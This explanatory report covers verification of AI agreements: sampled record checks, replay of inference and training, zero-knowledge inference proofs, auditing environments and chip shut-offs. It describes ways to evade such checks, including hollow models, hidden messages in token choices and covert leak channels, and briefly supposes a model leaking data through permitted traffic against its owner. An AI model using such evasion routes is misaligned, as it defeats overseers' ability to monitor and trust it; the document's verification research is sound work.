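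Finally, a replay may miss a false record, for example because the batch size left no trace. If checks catch only half of the false records they test, 3,000 checks have a 78 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 percent violation, and the verifier needs about 6,000 to restore the 95 percent chance.

Checks can also raise false alarms. If technical faults make one honest record in a thousand fail, 3,000 checks will produce three failures on average, as many as a cheater who falsified one record in a thousand would cause. The verifier would have to measure the normal failure rate first and find a way to tell faults from cheating.

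The chance of catching a violation also depends on what counts as one record. Cankaya assumes that a data centre with 200,000 chips might answer 17 billion requests a day. If the log listed a forbidden training run as a single job among them, a random sample would almost never include it. Sampling by chip-hours instead would make large jobs more likely to appear. But a run that breaks the draft treaty's limit could use just 200 chips full time, which is 0.1 percent of the chip-hours. Daily audits help because a violation that continues for weeks could be caught in any of many samples.

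### Replaying training

Training is harder to replay because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. To check a step in the middle of a run, the verifier needs a checkpoint from just before it.

In proof-of-learning, an early approach, the developer saves checkpoints throughout a run, along with the settings and data order. The verifier reruns training from some of these checkpoints and checks whether each result is close to the next saved checkpoint. Proof-of-training-data aims more specifically to show that a model came from the declared data and nothing else. Shavit's 2023 scheme needs a check of this kind because inspectors must confirm that a training transcript leads to the weights whose hash they found on a chip.

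With such methods, the verifier accepts a result that is merely close, so a developer might construct checkpoints that fall within the allowed difference without doing the declared training, or add a little forbidden data whose effect is smaller than that difference. The verifier also cannot tell from a genuine transcript whether the developer trained other models at the same time.

If replay were exact, the verifier would not need to allow for small differences between the original run and the recomputed one. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system for checking fine-tuning that a customer has paid someone else to do. The record fixes the training data in each batch, complete checkpoints, the reported error and the size of each change to the weights. The verifier then recomputes selected parts of the run on the same type of chip with the same software. In experiments on models with 7 to 14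 billion weights, the recomputed parts matched the original run exactly.

*ReplayAudit* also includes a separate checker that uses whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The checker has so far run only on a toy two-layer model.

These experiments show that a verifier can check samples of a training run, but checking a frontier run would take more storage and computing. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights for 100 days, and each full checkpoint takes 12 bytes per weight, or 840 gigabytes. Hourly checkpoints would fill about 2 petabytes and divide the run into 2,400 intervals. Checking 300 of them would repeat an eighth of the run. With a checkpoint every minute, 300 checks would repeat only 0.2 percent of the run, but the checkpoints would fill about 120 petabytes. Checking fewer intervals would also save computing, but would miss more violations.

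Training software is also more likely to add numbers in an unpredictable order, especially when it calculates weight updates and combines results from many chips. Cankaya notes that predictable alternatives exist and that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and reproducible. However, the June 2026 experiments covered only inference.

In a discussion of the working paper, Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready. Cankaya also refers readers to Amodo Design's June 2026 survey of algorithms for verifying inference and training.

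### Could a whole fleet be reproducible?

One reader of the working paper objected that exact replay requires far more from owners than the draft implies. Every part of the system has to behave predictably at once, including the math libraries, the communication between chips, the custom programs and the data pipeline. Outside vendors own much of that software, and any update could break the match. The reader expected this burden to slow permitted and forbidden work alike, and therefore to drive serious work onto unmonitored hardware.

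Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal for inference, and that a verifier needs to know little more than the order of additions. The reader then accepted this for inference but maintained that training was different.

Published measurements mostly support Cankaya on inference. The June 2026 experiments needed no special settings that slow the chips. An earlier method that forced identical results at every batch size reduced output by about 20 percent, but DeepSeek reports that its newer software adds minimal overhead.

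Software updates make replay harder but do not rule it out. Cankaya found that moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on A100s. The owner could keep updating its software if it recorded each version, but the auditing environment would need a working copy of every version for as long as the records could be challenged.

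The objection still stands for training. *ReplayAudit* matched its results on medium-sized models with the same type of chip and software, which is much easier than doing so for a frontier run across thousands of chips.

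## Checking the records with cryptographic proofs

To replay a workload, the owner has to load its model into an auditing environment that also contains the other side's computers. A zero-knowledge proof could make this unnecessary. Like the warhead test with preloaded detectors, it shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement might be "the model with this fingerprint gives this answer to this request". The verifier checks the proof on its own computer and never receives the weights. It doesn't need to trust the chips that produced the proof, because a flawed chip has practically no chance of making a false statement pass.

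### How a proof works

The owner first commits to the model's weights. An ordinary hash would expose later changes, but the proof must also show that a calculation used the committed weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses an error-correcting code for this. The code turns the weights into a longer, redundant file, so changing even one weight alters a large part of it. The verifier can then catch false weights by examining a few randomly chosen pieces.

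Next, the owner turns the model's work into equations. Most of that work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and a verifier can check a multiplication without repeating it. For example, suppose a table of inputs *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and a table of weights *W* has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The owner claims that their product *C* has rows (2, 7) and (6, 6). The verifier picks two random numbers, such as 5 and 3. Multiplying *W* by them gives (13, 9), and multiplying *A* by that gives (31, 48). Multiplying *C* by 5 and 3 also gives (31, 48), so the claim passes. If the owner had changed the last 6 in *C* to a 5, the second result would have been (31, 45) and the claim would have failed.

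Real systems use more elaborate versions of this shortcut, and the saving grows with the size of the tables. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method that needs on the order of *an* + *nb* equations to check the multiplication of an *a* × *n* table of inputs by an *n* × *b* table of weights, while the multiplication takes *anb* steps. With 1,000 tokens and a 5,000 × 5,000 table of weights, that is about 30 million equations, compared with 25 billion steps.

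The verifier in this example sees *W*. A zero-knowledge proof keeps *W* hidden by having the owner do the arithmetic and send results masked with random numbers, plus evidence that they fit the committed weights. The owner must not learn the test numbers until it has fixed its answer. Proof systems usually derive them from a hash of everything the owner has committed to so far, which also lets anyone check the proof later without contacting the owner.

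For steps that are not simple multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, the two sides agree on a table of inputs and results, and the owner proves that every result it used appears in the table. According to Solberg, a model with 32 billion weights requires about 700 billion such lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens.

Fast provers also use arithmetic in which numbers return to zero on reaching a fixed value, about 2.1 billion in Sable. A false total that was off by exactly that value would look correct, so Sable's equations include limits that keep every total below it.

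### From zkLLM to FlashProve

Early systems of this kind were too slow for regular use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that zkLLM, published in 2024, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights. ZKML, from the same year, took 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors for a version of GPT-2 with only 81 million weights.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these results:

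- Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes. The owner does this once per model, and the commitment then covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 with 24 processor cores proved about 110 tokens per second, or a 1,024-token request in about nine seconds.
- The proof for such a request was 18.78 megabytes.
- Checking it took 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. At the heaviest load, it took about 94 times as much.

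According to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026).

Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the overhead figures compare proving with reading a prompt. Writing a reply takes more time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead on an ordinary conversation would probably be lower.

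The limit of 16 million requests exists because the masking hides the weights for only a limited number of proofs. Solberg estimates that with Sable, which has no such masking, about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

FlashProve can't yet handle most real conversations, because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens. It also works only on mixture-of-experts models, and it hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Infobae reports that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left to future work. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced plans to use it in its commercial services, according to Ticong.

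The software could also contain mistakes. Anthropic's team wrote its security proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and built a slow verifier that follows them. The proofs don't cover the faster verifier meant for daily use, though the two verifiers agreed on every test. Rival states could reduce this risk by each writing their own verifier from the published specification.

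### The cost of proving a sample

An owner doesn't have to prove every answer. At 72 times the normal GPU time, proving one request in 100,000 adds

72 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00072,

or about 0.07 percent, to the total. At 94 times, it adds about 0.09 percent. This assumes that the selected requests take an average amount of computing.

The verifier may need even fewer proofs. As with replay, if one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If each request had 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce 3,000 FlashProve proofs in about eight hours, and a single processor thread could check them in less than a day. A data centre that answers 17 billion requests a day would produce 170,000 proofs daily at a rate of one per 100,000 requests. That would use up a commitment in about three months, and the owner would then need another 39 minutes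 to make a new one.

Sampled proofs have the same limits as sampled replays. The owner has to commit to its answers before it learns which ones to prove, and if only one answer is forbidden, a sample will almost certainly miss it.

Song, an independent researcher, saves computing differently, by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation behind each reply. At the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computing wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace full proofs with a sampling check that takes less work.

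Song's default setting suits a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, because a substitution would make nearly all of the computation wrong. It would suit an arms-control verifier much less, because it tolerates changes to just under half of the tokens in a reply, which leaves plenty of room for hidden messages.

### Exact proofs of inexact arithmetic

FlashProve and Sable prove calculations with whole numbers, but AI chips normally use rounded decimals, and the order of addition can change the result. Both therefore use a whole-number version of the model, with every rounding step fixed in advance. A valid proof shows what this version would output, which may differ from the ordinary model's output.

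The difference is large enough to matter for FlashProve. Researchers compared 192 stored replies, written with ordinary arithmetic, with the tokens the whole-number model preferred, and none matched at every position, according to Ticong. They scored the replies without generating full proofs. The result doesn't suggest that anyone had swapped the model.

Small differences are enough to explain the result. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top-ranked token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. Even at the lower rate, if positions were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely less than 0.1 percent of the time. A verifier that required an exact match would therefore accuse almost every honest owner.

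One solution is to accept small differences. FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply but allows each one to differ from the model's first choice. The researchers measured no loss of speed from this. But a looser test makes it easier to pass off another model's answer or to hide a message in the choice of tokens. FlashProve also does not check the random choice of tokens, and it would treat a reply that someone had cut short as complete.

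The owner could instead serve the whole-number model to its users, which is Solberg's approach. A Sable proof covers the entire reply, including the random choices and the point where the text stops. On one RTX PRO 6000 chip, proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, depending on the length and number of texts.

Users would get a somewhat worse model. On a standard set of texts, Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3 percent higher. Two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. When handling 32 conversations at once, the whole-number version generated tokens at 79 percent of the speed of a common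 8-bit version. An agreement could require owners to accept these losses, but companies would have a commercial reason to resist.

Song tries to prove the ordinary rounded calculation directly, by showing that each sampled step falls within the error that rounding can cause. In tests on more than 3.8 million blocks and rows of these calculations from five models, no honest one failed. But the largest model with a reported proof at the full security setting has only 0.6 billion weights, and that proof took 450 seconds of GPU time. The formal argument that the fastest version hides all secrets is also unfinished.

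| System | Model tested | Time on one GPU | Hides the weights | Arithmetic proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds per run | Yes | Whole-number version |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes | Whole-number version |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | No | Whole-number version that users also receive |
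| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds per reply | Intended, argument unfinished | Samples of the ordinary calculation |

The times come from different chips and cover different amounts of work, so they are only a rough guide to relative speed.

### What a valid proof leaves open

These proofs fit best with a rule that a cluster may run only approved models. Officials would test a model, record its commitment and later ask for proofs that the cluster's answers came from that model. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), suggests such proofs could help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements".

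Like a matching hash, a valid proof does not show how people used the answer, so inspectors would still need project records and interviews to check compliance with a rule about the purpose of the work.

The proof also doesn't show what else the chips were doing. Song notes that the proven statement is about a calculation the provider has, not about which chip performed it. An owner could answer users on a few machines, train a forbidden model on the rest, and give valid proofs for every answer. The verifier would still need power sensors or network taps to find the missing chip-hours.

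A valid proof can even make those chip-hours harder to find. Song describes the "Hollow-LLM" attack, published by other researchers in 2026, in which the owner commits to a model that looks large but has weights, such as zeros, that make most of the computing trivial. Suppose an owner declares 400 billion weights but does only the computing needed for a model a tenth that size. An inspector who estimated computing from the declared size would credit the owner with ten times the work it did, and the owner could use the spare capacity for a hidden job. Testing the model before approving it would help, because a hollow model would probably perform badly for its size.

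### Proofs of training

A proof that a model produced an answer does not show whether the model's training was permitted. To show that, the developer would have to prove that the declared data and code produced the committed weights, or at least that the run stayed below a FLOP ceiling. Research groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed proofs of the amount of computing used in training, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification. Most published proof systems cover inference. Researchers have extended proofs to fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, but nobody has published a proof of a frontier model's full training.

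One reason is the computing time that proofs take. If proofs of training took the same multiple of GPU time as FlashProve's proofs of inference, a 100-day run would need 7,200 days of proving on the same chips, or almost 20 years. Proving one step in 10,000 would cut the extra time to about 0.7 percent, but the verifier could miss a short stretch of forbidden training.

FlashProve spreads its 39 minutes of preparation over millions of requests because the weights stay the same. Training changes the weights at every step, so the developer would need commitments to the weights from before and after each step it proves. Whole-number arithmetic may also be more harmful in training, because each step changes the weights by tiny amounts that coarse rounding could erase.

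Like a training transcript, even a working proof of training would cover only the run that the developer declared.

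## Protecting the secrets of the inspected party

Cryptographic proofs do not yet cover most of the work on a cluster, so a verifier still needs people or equipment close to the owner's secrets. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the verifier is a government working with all its domestic companies to steal the owner's weights, code and data. Even an owner who has followed the rules may therefore have good reason to refuse an inspection.

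Inspectors can find it hard to tell whether an owner who refuses a request is hiding a legitimate secret or a violation. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself, according to research that Harack and colleagues cite.

### What an inspection could expose

| Secret | What a rival could do with it | How it could get out |
|---|---|---|
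| Model weights | Run the model without paying to train it | Computers or devices that handle the weights |
| Algorithms and training methods | Train its own models more cheaply | Inspectors who read code, detailed findings |
| Customer data | Spy on people, companies and agencies | Stored copies of network traffic |
| Military and intelligence work | Learn what an agency is working on, and where | Job labels, interviews, site visits |
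| Locations and layouts of sites | Plan a cyberattack, sabotage or a military strike | Inspectors, location checks on chips |
| National computing capacity | Judge how fast the state could expand its AI work | A long series of routine reports |

Human inspectors are the hardest of these routes to control, because nobody can wipe their memories. Cankaya suggests the owner could insist on inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another. Devices are easier to confine, but they handle far more data. Even an approved result can reveal secrets, and so can side channels, which are unintended signals such as radio emissions, sound or small changes in power use.

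How many of the owner's secrets an inspection exposes depends partly on what the verifier already knows. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection exposes nothing new if spies have already discovered everything it might accidentally reveal. Revealing a data centre's location, for example, may give away a secret if the centre is military, but hardly does if it is a large commercial one.

For military sites, Harack and colleagues suggest putting data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the owner would then move it to a secret place. This would protect the chips from attack, but inspectors could not easily return to check the equipment, and the usual location checks would reveal where the container is. A simpler precaution is to build AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors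 see less of it.

### How an auditing environment works

The auditing environment in Cankaya's design lets the verifier's computers read secret records but prevents them from reporting anything on their own. It consists of at least three small computer clusters inside the owner's data centre. The owner trusts the makers of one cluster, the verifier trusts the makers of another, and a third party supplies a third. The clusters use different hardware and software, and their only outside connections are a few guarded links.

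An audit has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the hashes it wants to check over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The owner also watches the fibre for light travelling the wrong way.
2. The owner supplies the matching records, and optical splitters give each cluster an identical copy.
3. Each cluster checks the records as in the replay challenge described earlier.
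4. Each cluster gives its answer in a fixed format that leaves no choice of wording. If the answers differ, none of them leaves.
5. The agreed answer leaves through the owner's equipment, which filters it in the same way as a network tap's hashes. Both sides receive a copy.

If the records pass, the answer contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If they fail, the answer can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

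The comparison in the fourth step protects both sides. The verifier's cluster has read the owner's secrets, but it cannot send them out unless the other two clusters produce the same message. The owner's cluster could falsely approve a forbidden job, but the verifier's cluster would produce a different message.

This protection depends on the clusters having different weaknesses. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of secretly taking over each of the three clusters. If those chances are independent, the chance of taking over all three is one in a million. If all three run the same flawed program, it could still be 1 percent.

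Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers whose outputs must match, though mainly to catch faults rather than attackers. TrustGuard, a research project, comes closer to the problem here by using a small, simple device to check a more complex processor's work before any result can leave. The researchers built a prototype, but the design assumes that everyone trusts the checking device, which rival states would not.

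Some practical problems remain unsolved. Cankaya does not yet know how to install the clusters securely or how to power them, since power lines can carry hidden signals. A device also has to turn the owner's records into light before the splitters can copy them, and neither side will want the other to control that device alone.

### Why a few bits matter

The verifier's main worry at the monitored cluster is that the owner will smuggle out the results of forbidden work. Most such results are useful only in large quantities, so the verifier can tolerate a small leak. Cankaya considers keeping hidden channels below kilobits (thousands of bits) per second much more realistic than eliminating them. Even at 1,000 bits per second, smuggling out a large model would take decades.

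In the auditing environment, the owner fears a leak because the verifier's computers can search the secret records and send out only the most valuable part. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 possible answers to a question, such as how much computing went into a secret model. If the records included a 256-bit encryption key, which is a common type, it could leak in less than three seconds at 100 bits per second, and the thief could then read any files encrypted with it. Cankaya therefore warns that even a single-digit number of bits can matter.

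A cluster can also leak information by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The disagreement blocks the result, and the verifier learns one bit from its absence. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

The limit would have to be strict. If the environment ran 1,000 audits a day and the parties tolerated one fault a day, a hostile cluster could send about ten bits a day, or 3,650 bits a year, by choosing which audit to disrupt. If the environment instead released one combined verdict each day, the verifier could not tell which audit had failed, so the total would fall to 365 bits a year, but the verifier would learn less about a genuine problem.

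Side channels require stricter protection for the same reason. Engineers can weaken a stray signal with shielding and filters, or drown it out with noise. Governments already use shielded rooms for secret work, but workers assemble much of the equipment by hand, including the best power-line filters, so protecting every large data centre this way would be slow. The auditing environment might fill only three server racks, which makes stronger shielding and constant guarding more practical.

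### A shared data centre in a neutral country

Harack and colleagues propose examining the records at a mutually verified data centre. A third country or an international body would run the site, and both the prover and the verifier would inspect and monitor it. Nothing could enter or leave without both sides' agreement. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data if it feared an attack on the building.

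The two proposals protect different secrets. An auditing environment in the owner's building lets the model's weights stay there, and Cankaya says that confidential data should not leave the building even in encrypted form. The verifier may have secrets too. Harack and colleagues expect it to bring private tests of a model's abilities, which would lose their value if the developer could train the model to pass them. These tests would be safer at a neutral site, but the owner would have to send its weights abroad.

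The number of auditing sites also affects the risk of a leak. Suppose each auditing environment has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious leak in a year. With 100 separate environments, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent. One shared site would be easier to guard, but a single leak there could expose the secrets of every company that used it.

Harack and colleagues rely more on hardware that both sides have inspected, including chips with confidential computing, while Cankaya doubts that rivals can ever trust complex chips in this way. The proposals are still compatible, because the parties could install Cankaya's separate clusters at the neutral site.

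Harack and colleagues write that construction of a neutral site could plausibly begin immediately, but that the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Several of their verification schemes depend on such a site and would have to change if it proved impossible to secure. The auditing environment would face many of the same problems, but the two sides would not have to agree on a host country.

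Either site could admit human assessors when automated tests gave an unclear result. Microsoft and Huawei offer a commercial precedent, having let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. Under Harack and colleagues' proposal, an assessor would see only material that the prover had agreed to show, and would send out one bit for each judgement, for example by raising a flag that people outside the building can see.

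Afterwards, assessors might have to avoid jobs with governments and leading AI companies for several years. In extreme cases, they might live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider isolation unworkable in most situations, but possibly preferable to letting an important agreement collapse. Assessors would be most useful for checking short documents, such as a company's plan for using a model, and less useful for checking a model's weights, which nobody can read through and understand.

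### Does better assurance always expose more?

An article in War on the Rocks argues that verification of AI is caught in a cycle. Getting more assurance may expose valuable information. Limiting that exposure leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI tools would help the verifier detect violations, but would also help it learn other things from the same data.

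The article's example is an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. To check that a run stayed within its declared size, a monitor might examine chip inventories, network traffic and the training job itself. The monitor could also learn how quickly a state can bring more chips into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Records of broken or unavailable chips could reveal how reliable the state's computing is.

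Random sampling partly avoids the trade-off between assurance and secrecy. A verifier that checks 3,000 records instead of 300 can rule out a violation rate of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. If the auditing environment works, the verifier still learns only that a compliant owner passed. However, a leak from the environment would be worse, because ten times as many records enter it.

Some checks of honest records will fail because of technical faults. The verifier will then want to know what went wrong, and the owner may have to reveal more than the pass-or-fail result. Investigating a failed check may therefore expose more secrets than routine checks do.

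It also applies to information that never enters the auditing environment. The verifier can combine chip counts and locations with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, and cryptography cannot remove its knowledge of where the buildings are.

An article in *War on the Rocks* proposes a design requirement called filterability. The inspected party should be able to check what a monitoring channel collected, kept and disclosed, instead of relying on a promise that inspectors will ignore everything else. The auditing environment meets much of this requirement in theory, because the owner sees every message that leaves it. The article describes success against a hostile state as conjecture, and no published test has demonstrated it.

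Owners can also ask to delay inspection. Commitments let an owner open its records months later, when some of the secrets are less valuable. Such delays are better for protecting trade secrets than for preventing a dangerous run, because a violator with 1,000 H100s could finish several runs of 10^24 FLOP if the first check came six months later.

### Would inspection make models harder to steal?

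The measures that stop an owner from smuggling out results would also hinder a thief. In Cankaya's design, guards or cameras monitor who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, and sensors watch for suspicious radio signals and sounds. The network taps and Rinberg and colleagues' replay scheme would make it harder to send out stolen weights unnoticed.

But inspection also gives thieves new targets. The owner has to keep an archive of traffic it might otherwise have deleted, and more people learn how the building works. Some of the monitoring equipment comes from the state the owner fears. Cankaya aims for a monitored site to be at least as secure as it was before, which requires every added device to meet that standard.

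The net effect of inspection on security probably depends on the site. A company with ordinary commercial security has more to fear from criminals, dishonest employees and other states than from closely watched inspectors, so its security could well improve. A military data centre already has guards and few outside connections, so it would gain little and take on new risks. At both kinds of site, physical barriers protect weights better than they protect algorithms, because an employee can remember an idea and take it to another company.

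Cankaya's draft design considers only human adversaries, but a reader of the draft suggested that a model could itself work against its owner by sending information through permitted traffic. The hashes would match because the model did produce that traffic. The verifier could examine the content of the messages, but this would bring the inspection closer to customers' private data.

### What happens to customers' conversations

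If an agreement relies on network taps, the owner has to store customers' questions for as long as the verifier may ask about them, though it can sometimes regenerate the answers instead of storing them. Storing this data conflicts with some companies' promises to delete customer data, so an agreement would have to override those promises, exempt some customers or accept a gap in the records.

An audit is unlikely to examine any one conversation. If a data centre answers 17 billion requests a day and the verifier samples 3,000 of them, each request has about a 1 in 5.7 million chance of being selected. A person who sends ten requests a day would have about a 0.06 percent chance of having one selected in a year. The archive is a greater threat to privacy, since a hacker who broke into it could read everyone's conversations.

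To check that only approved models ran, the auditing computers need the text of the selected conversations just to rerun the work, but to enforce a ban on certain uses, they have to interpret it. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could do this, and cites Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to study how customers use its Claude models, which gives staff only high-level summaries. Clio is evidence that software can analyse private conversations without showing them to people, but Anthropic controls both the software and the data, and neither side of a treaty would control both.

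### Is chip regulation mass surveillance?

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander answers critics who see proposals to monitor AI chips as the start of an "Orwellian dystopia" or "global panopticon". He defends Plan A, a proposed deal under which the United States and China would each know where all the AI chips are. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and submit to inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic information, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they run the code they claim to run.

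Alexander compares this to American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers and pharmacies that handle them also have to register, pass inspections and keep records. The rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but most people who don't make or sell the drugs hardly notice them. He expects AI chip rules to be easier to enforce, because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. His rough guess is that chip prices would rise by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year.

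Ordinary computers would be exempt. Even the draft treaty would allow unregistered clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth $640,000 at Alexander's price of $40,000 each. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If production of these devices nearly doubled, governments might have to limit it or require chips that cannot train AI.

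His comparison works well for factories, sales and large data centres. It works less well for a ban on certain uses, because enforcing one means examining what individuals ask a model. The rules on medicines also involve some surveillance of individuals, since pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can search, but a prescription reveals much less about a person than a year of conversations with a chatbot. A government could therefore weaken the surveillance objection considerably by limiting inspections to chips and training runs.

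Plan A also restricts freedom directly. From 2030, the two governments would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander accepts that this is a drawback, though he doubts that companies would still give away models that cost billions of dollars to train.

### Remote shut-off

Plan A also differs from drug regulation in that it would give a foreign government control over the regulated product. AI chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time. A shut-off could stop a forbidden run before it finished, whereas inspectors can only report a violation, and sanctions may take months to have any effect. The shut-off would also reassure each state that the other could not leave the agreement and race ahead with the chips it already had.

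If either country can shut off the other's chips on its own, it could use the same switch to paralyse the other's data centres in a crisis. Requiring both countries to approve a shut-off makes sabotage harder, but it also lets a violator veto its own punishment. Harack and colleagues explain that if chips need regular permission to run and the inspected state issues that permission, the state can leave the agreement and keep its computing. If the verifier issues it, the state could lose the use of its chips by leaving.

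A state could instead place some of its chips in a neutral data centre. It would lose access to those chips if it broke the agreement, but nobody would need to build a switch into the rest. The threat would be weaker, since the state would keep the chips it had at home.

NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, opposes any built-in switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a control would help hackers by creating a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the encrypted messages. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. NVIDIA does not object to optional monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

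Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since few foreign customers would want a chip that the US government could disable. Its objection to secret controls is also weaker against a switch that both governments have openly agreed to. But the switch would still be a security risk, because anyone who stole the means to send a valid stop command might halt a large share of the world's AI computing at once, including services that have nothing to do with the agreement.

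The mere possibility of such controls led China's internet regulator to summon Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents. According to China Daily (2025), it cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor (Tang, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, 2025).

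The timing suggests that trade politics may have played a part, because the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier. But the regulator also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act that May, and although the bill had made no progress since, it had already given China a public reason to distrust the chips.

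A later version of the act did not require a remote shut-off or location-tracking technology, and it let companies count some of their existing security practices towards compliance. A House committee approved this version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the bill changed little in the talks over the annual defence bill, so the final text probably does not require a shut-off either.

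If the United States unilaterally added a shutoff device to exported chips, it would gain some power over the chips' users but make a joint inspection system harder to negotiate. China would have more reason to replace American chips with its own and to suspect any monitoring equipment that American companies supplied. Rival states would probably find it easier to start with devices that can record a violation but cannot stop a machine.

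## Responding when a check fails

Each of these checks can fail even when the owner has followed the rules. Cankaya uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of telling an error from cheating. An owner that can pass off any anomaly as a malfunction has less reason to fear detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

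### What each failure can mean

| What went wrong | Possible innocent cause | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner cannot produce a record | A disk failed, or staff deleted the file too early | A second copy |
| A record does not match its fingerprint | One bit changed in storage | A second copy, or a search for the changed bit |
| A replay gives a different result | The log had the wrong batch size or software version, or a chip was faulty | A rerun with corrected settings on other machines |
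| The auditing computers disagree | One side's software has a bug | A repeat of the audit on spare machines |
| An AI inspector classifies a job as forbidden | It misunderstood the code or conversation | Review by people or a different inspector |

An owner who cannot produce a matching record fails the challenge and is responsible for the gap, though the failure does not show whether anyone cheated. This rule is reasonable because the owner can cheaply prevent most accidental losses by keeping a second copy. If each stored copy has a 0.1 percent chance of damage, an owner with one copy will fail about one check in 1,000. An owner with two copies that fail independently will fail about one in a million.

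The owner can sometimes repair a damaged record too. A 10,000-byte record has 80,000 bits, and a computer can try reversing each one in turn within seconds. If one of these versions matches the fingerprint, it is almost certainly the original, and the audit can continue.

A failed replay is harder to interpret, because a wrong setting in the log and a false description of the job can look the same at first. A suspicious classification is even weaker evidence of a violation, because the record may be accurate and the dispute is about what the work was for.

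### Deterring a covert adversary

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell describe a party that is willing to cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They think this fits many businesses and governments, for which being caught would be too embarrassing. Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance, called the deterrence factor, of detecting any attempt to cheat, but they do not make cheating impossible. This factor is one half in the basic version and reaches nine tenths in a version with more checking.

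How high this chance must be depends on what the cheater could gain or lose. Cankaya gives the condition for deterrence as

probability of detection × penalty > expected gain.

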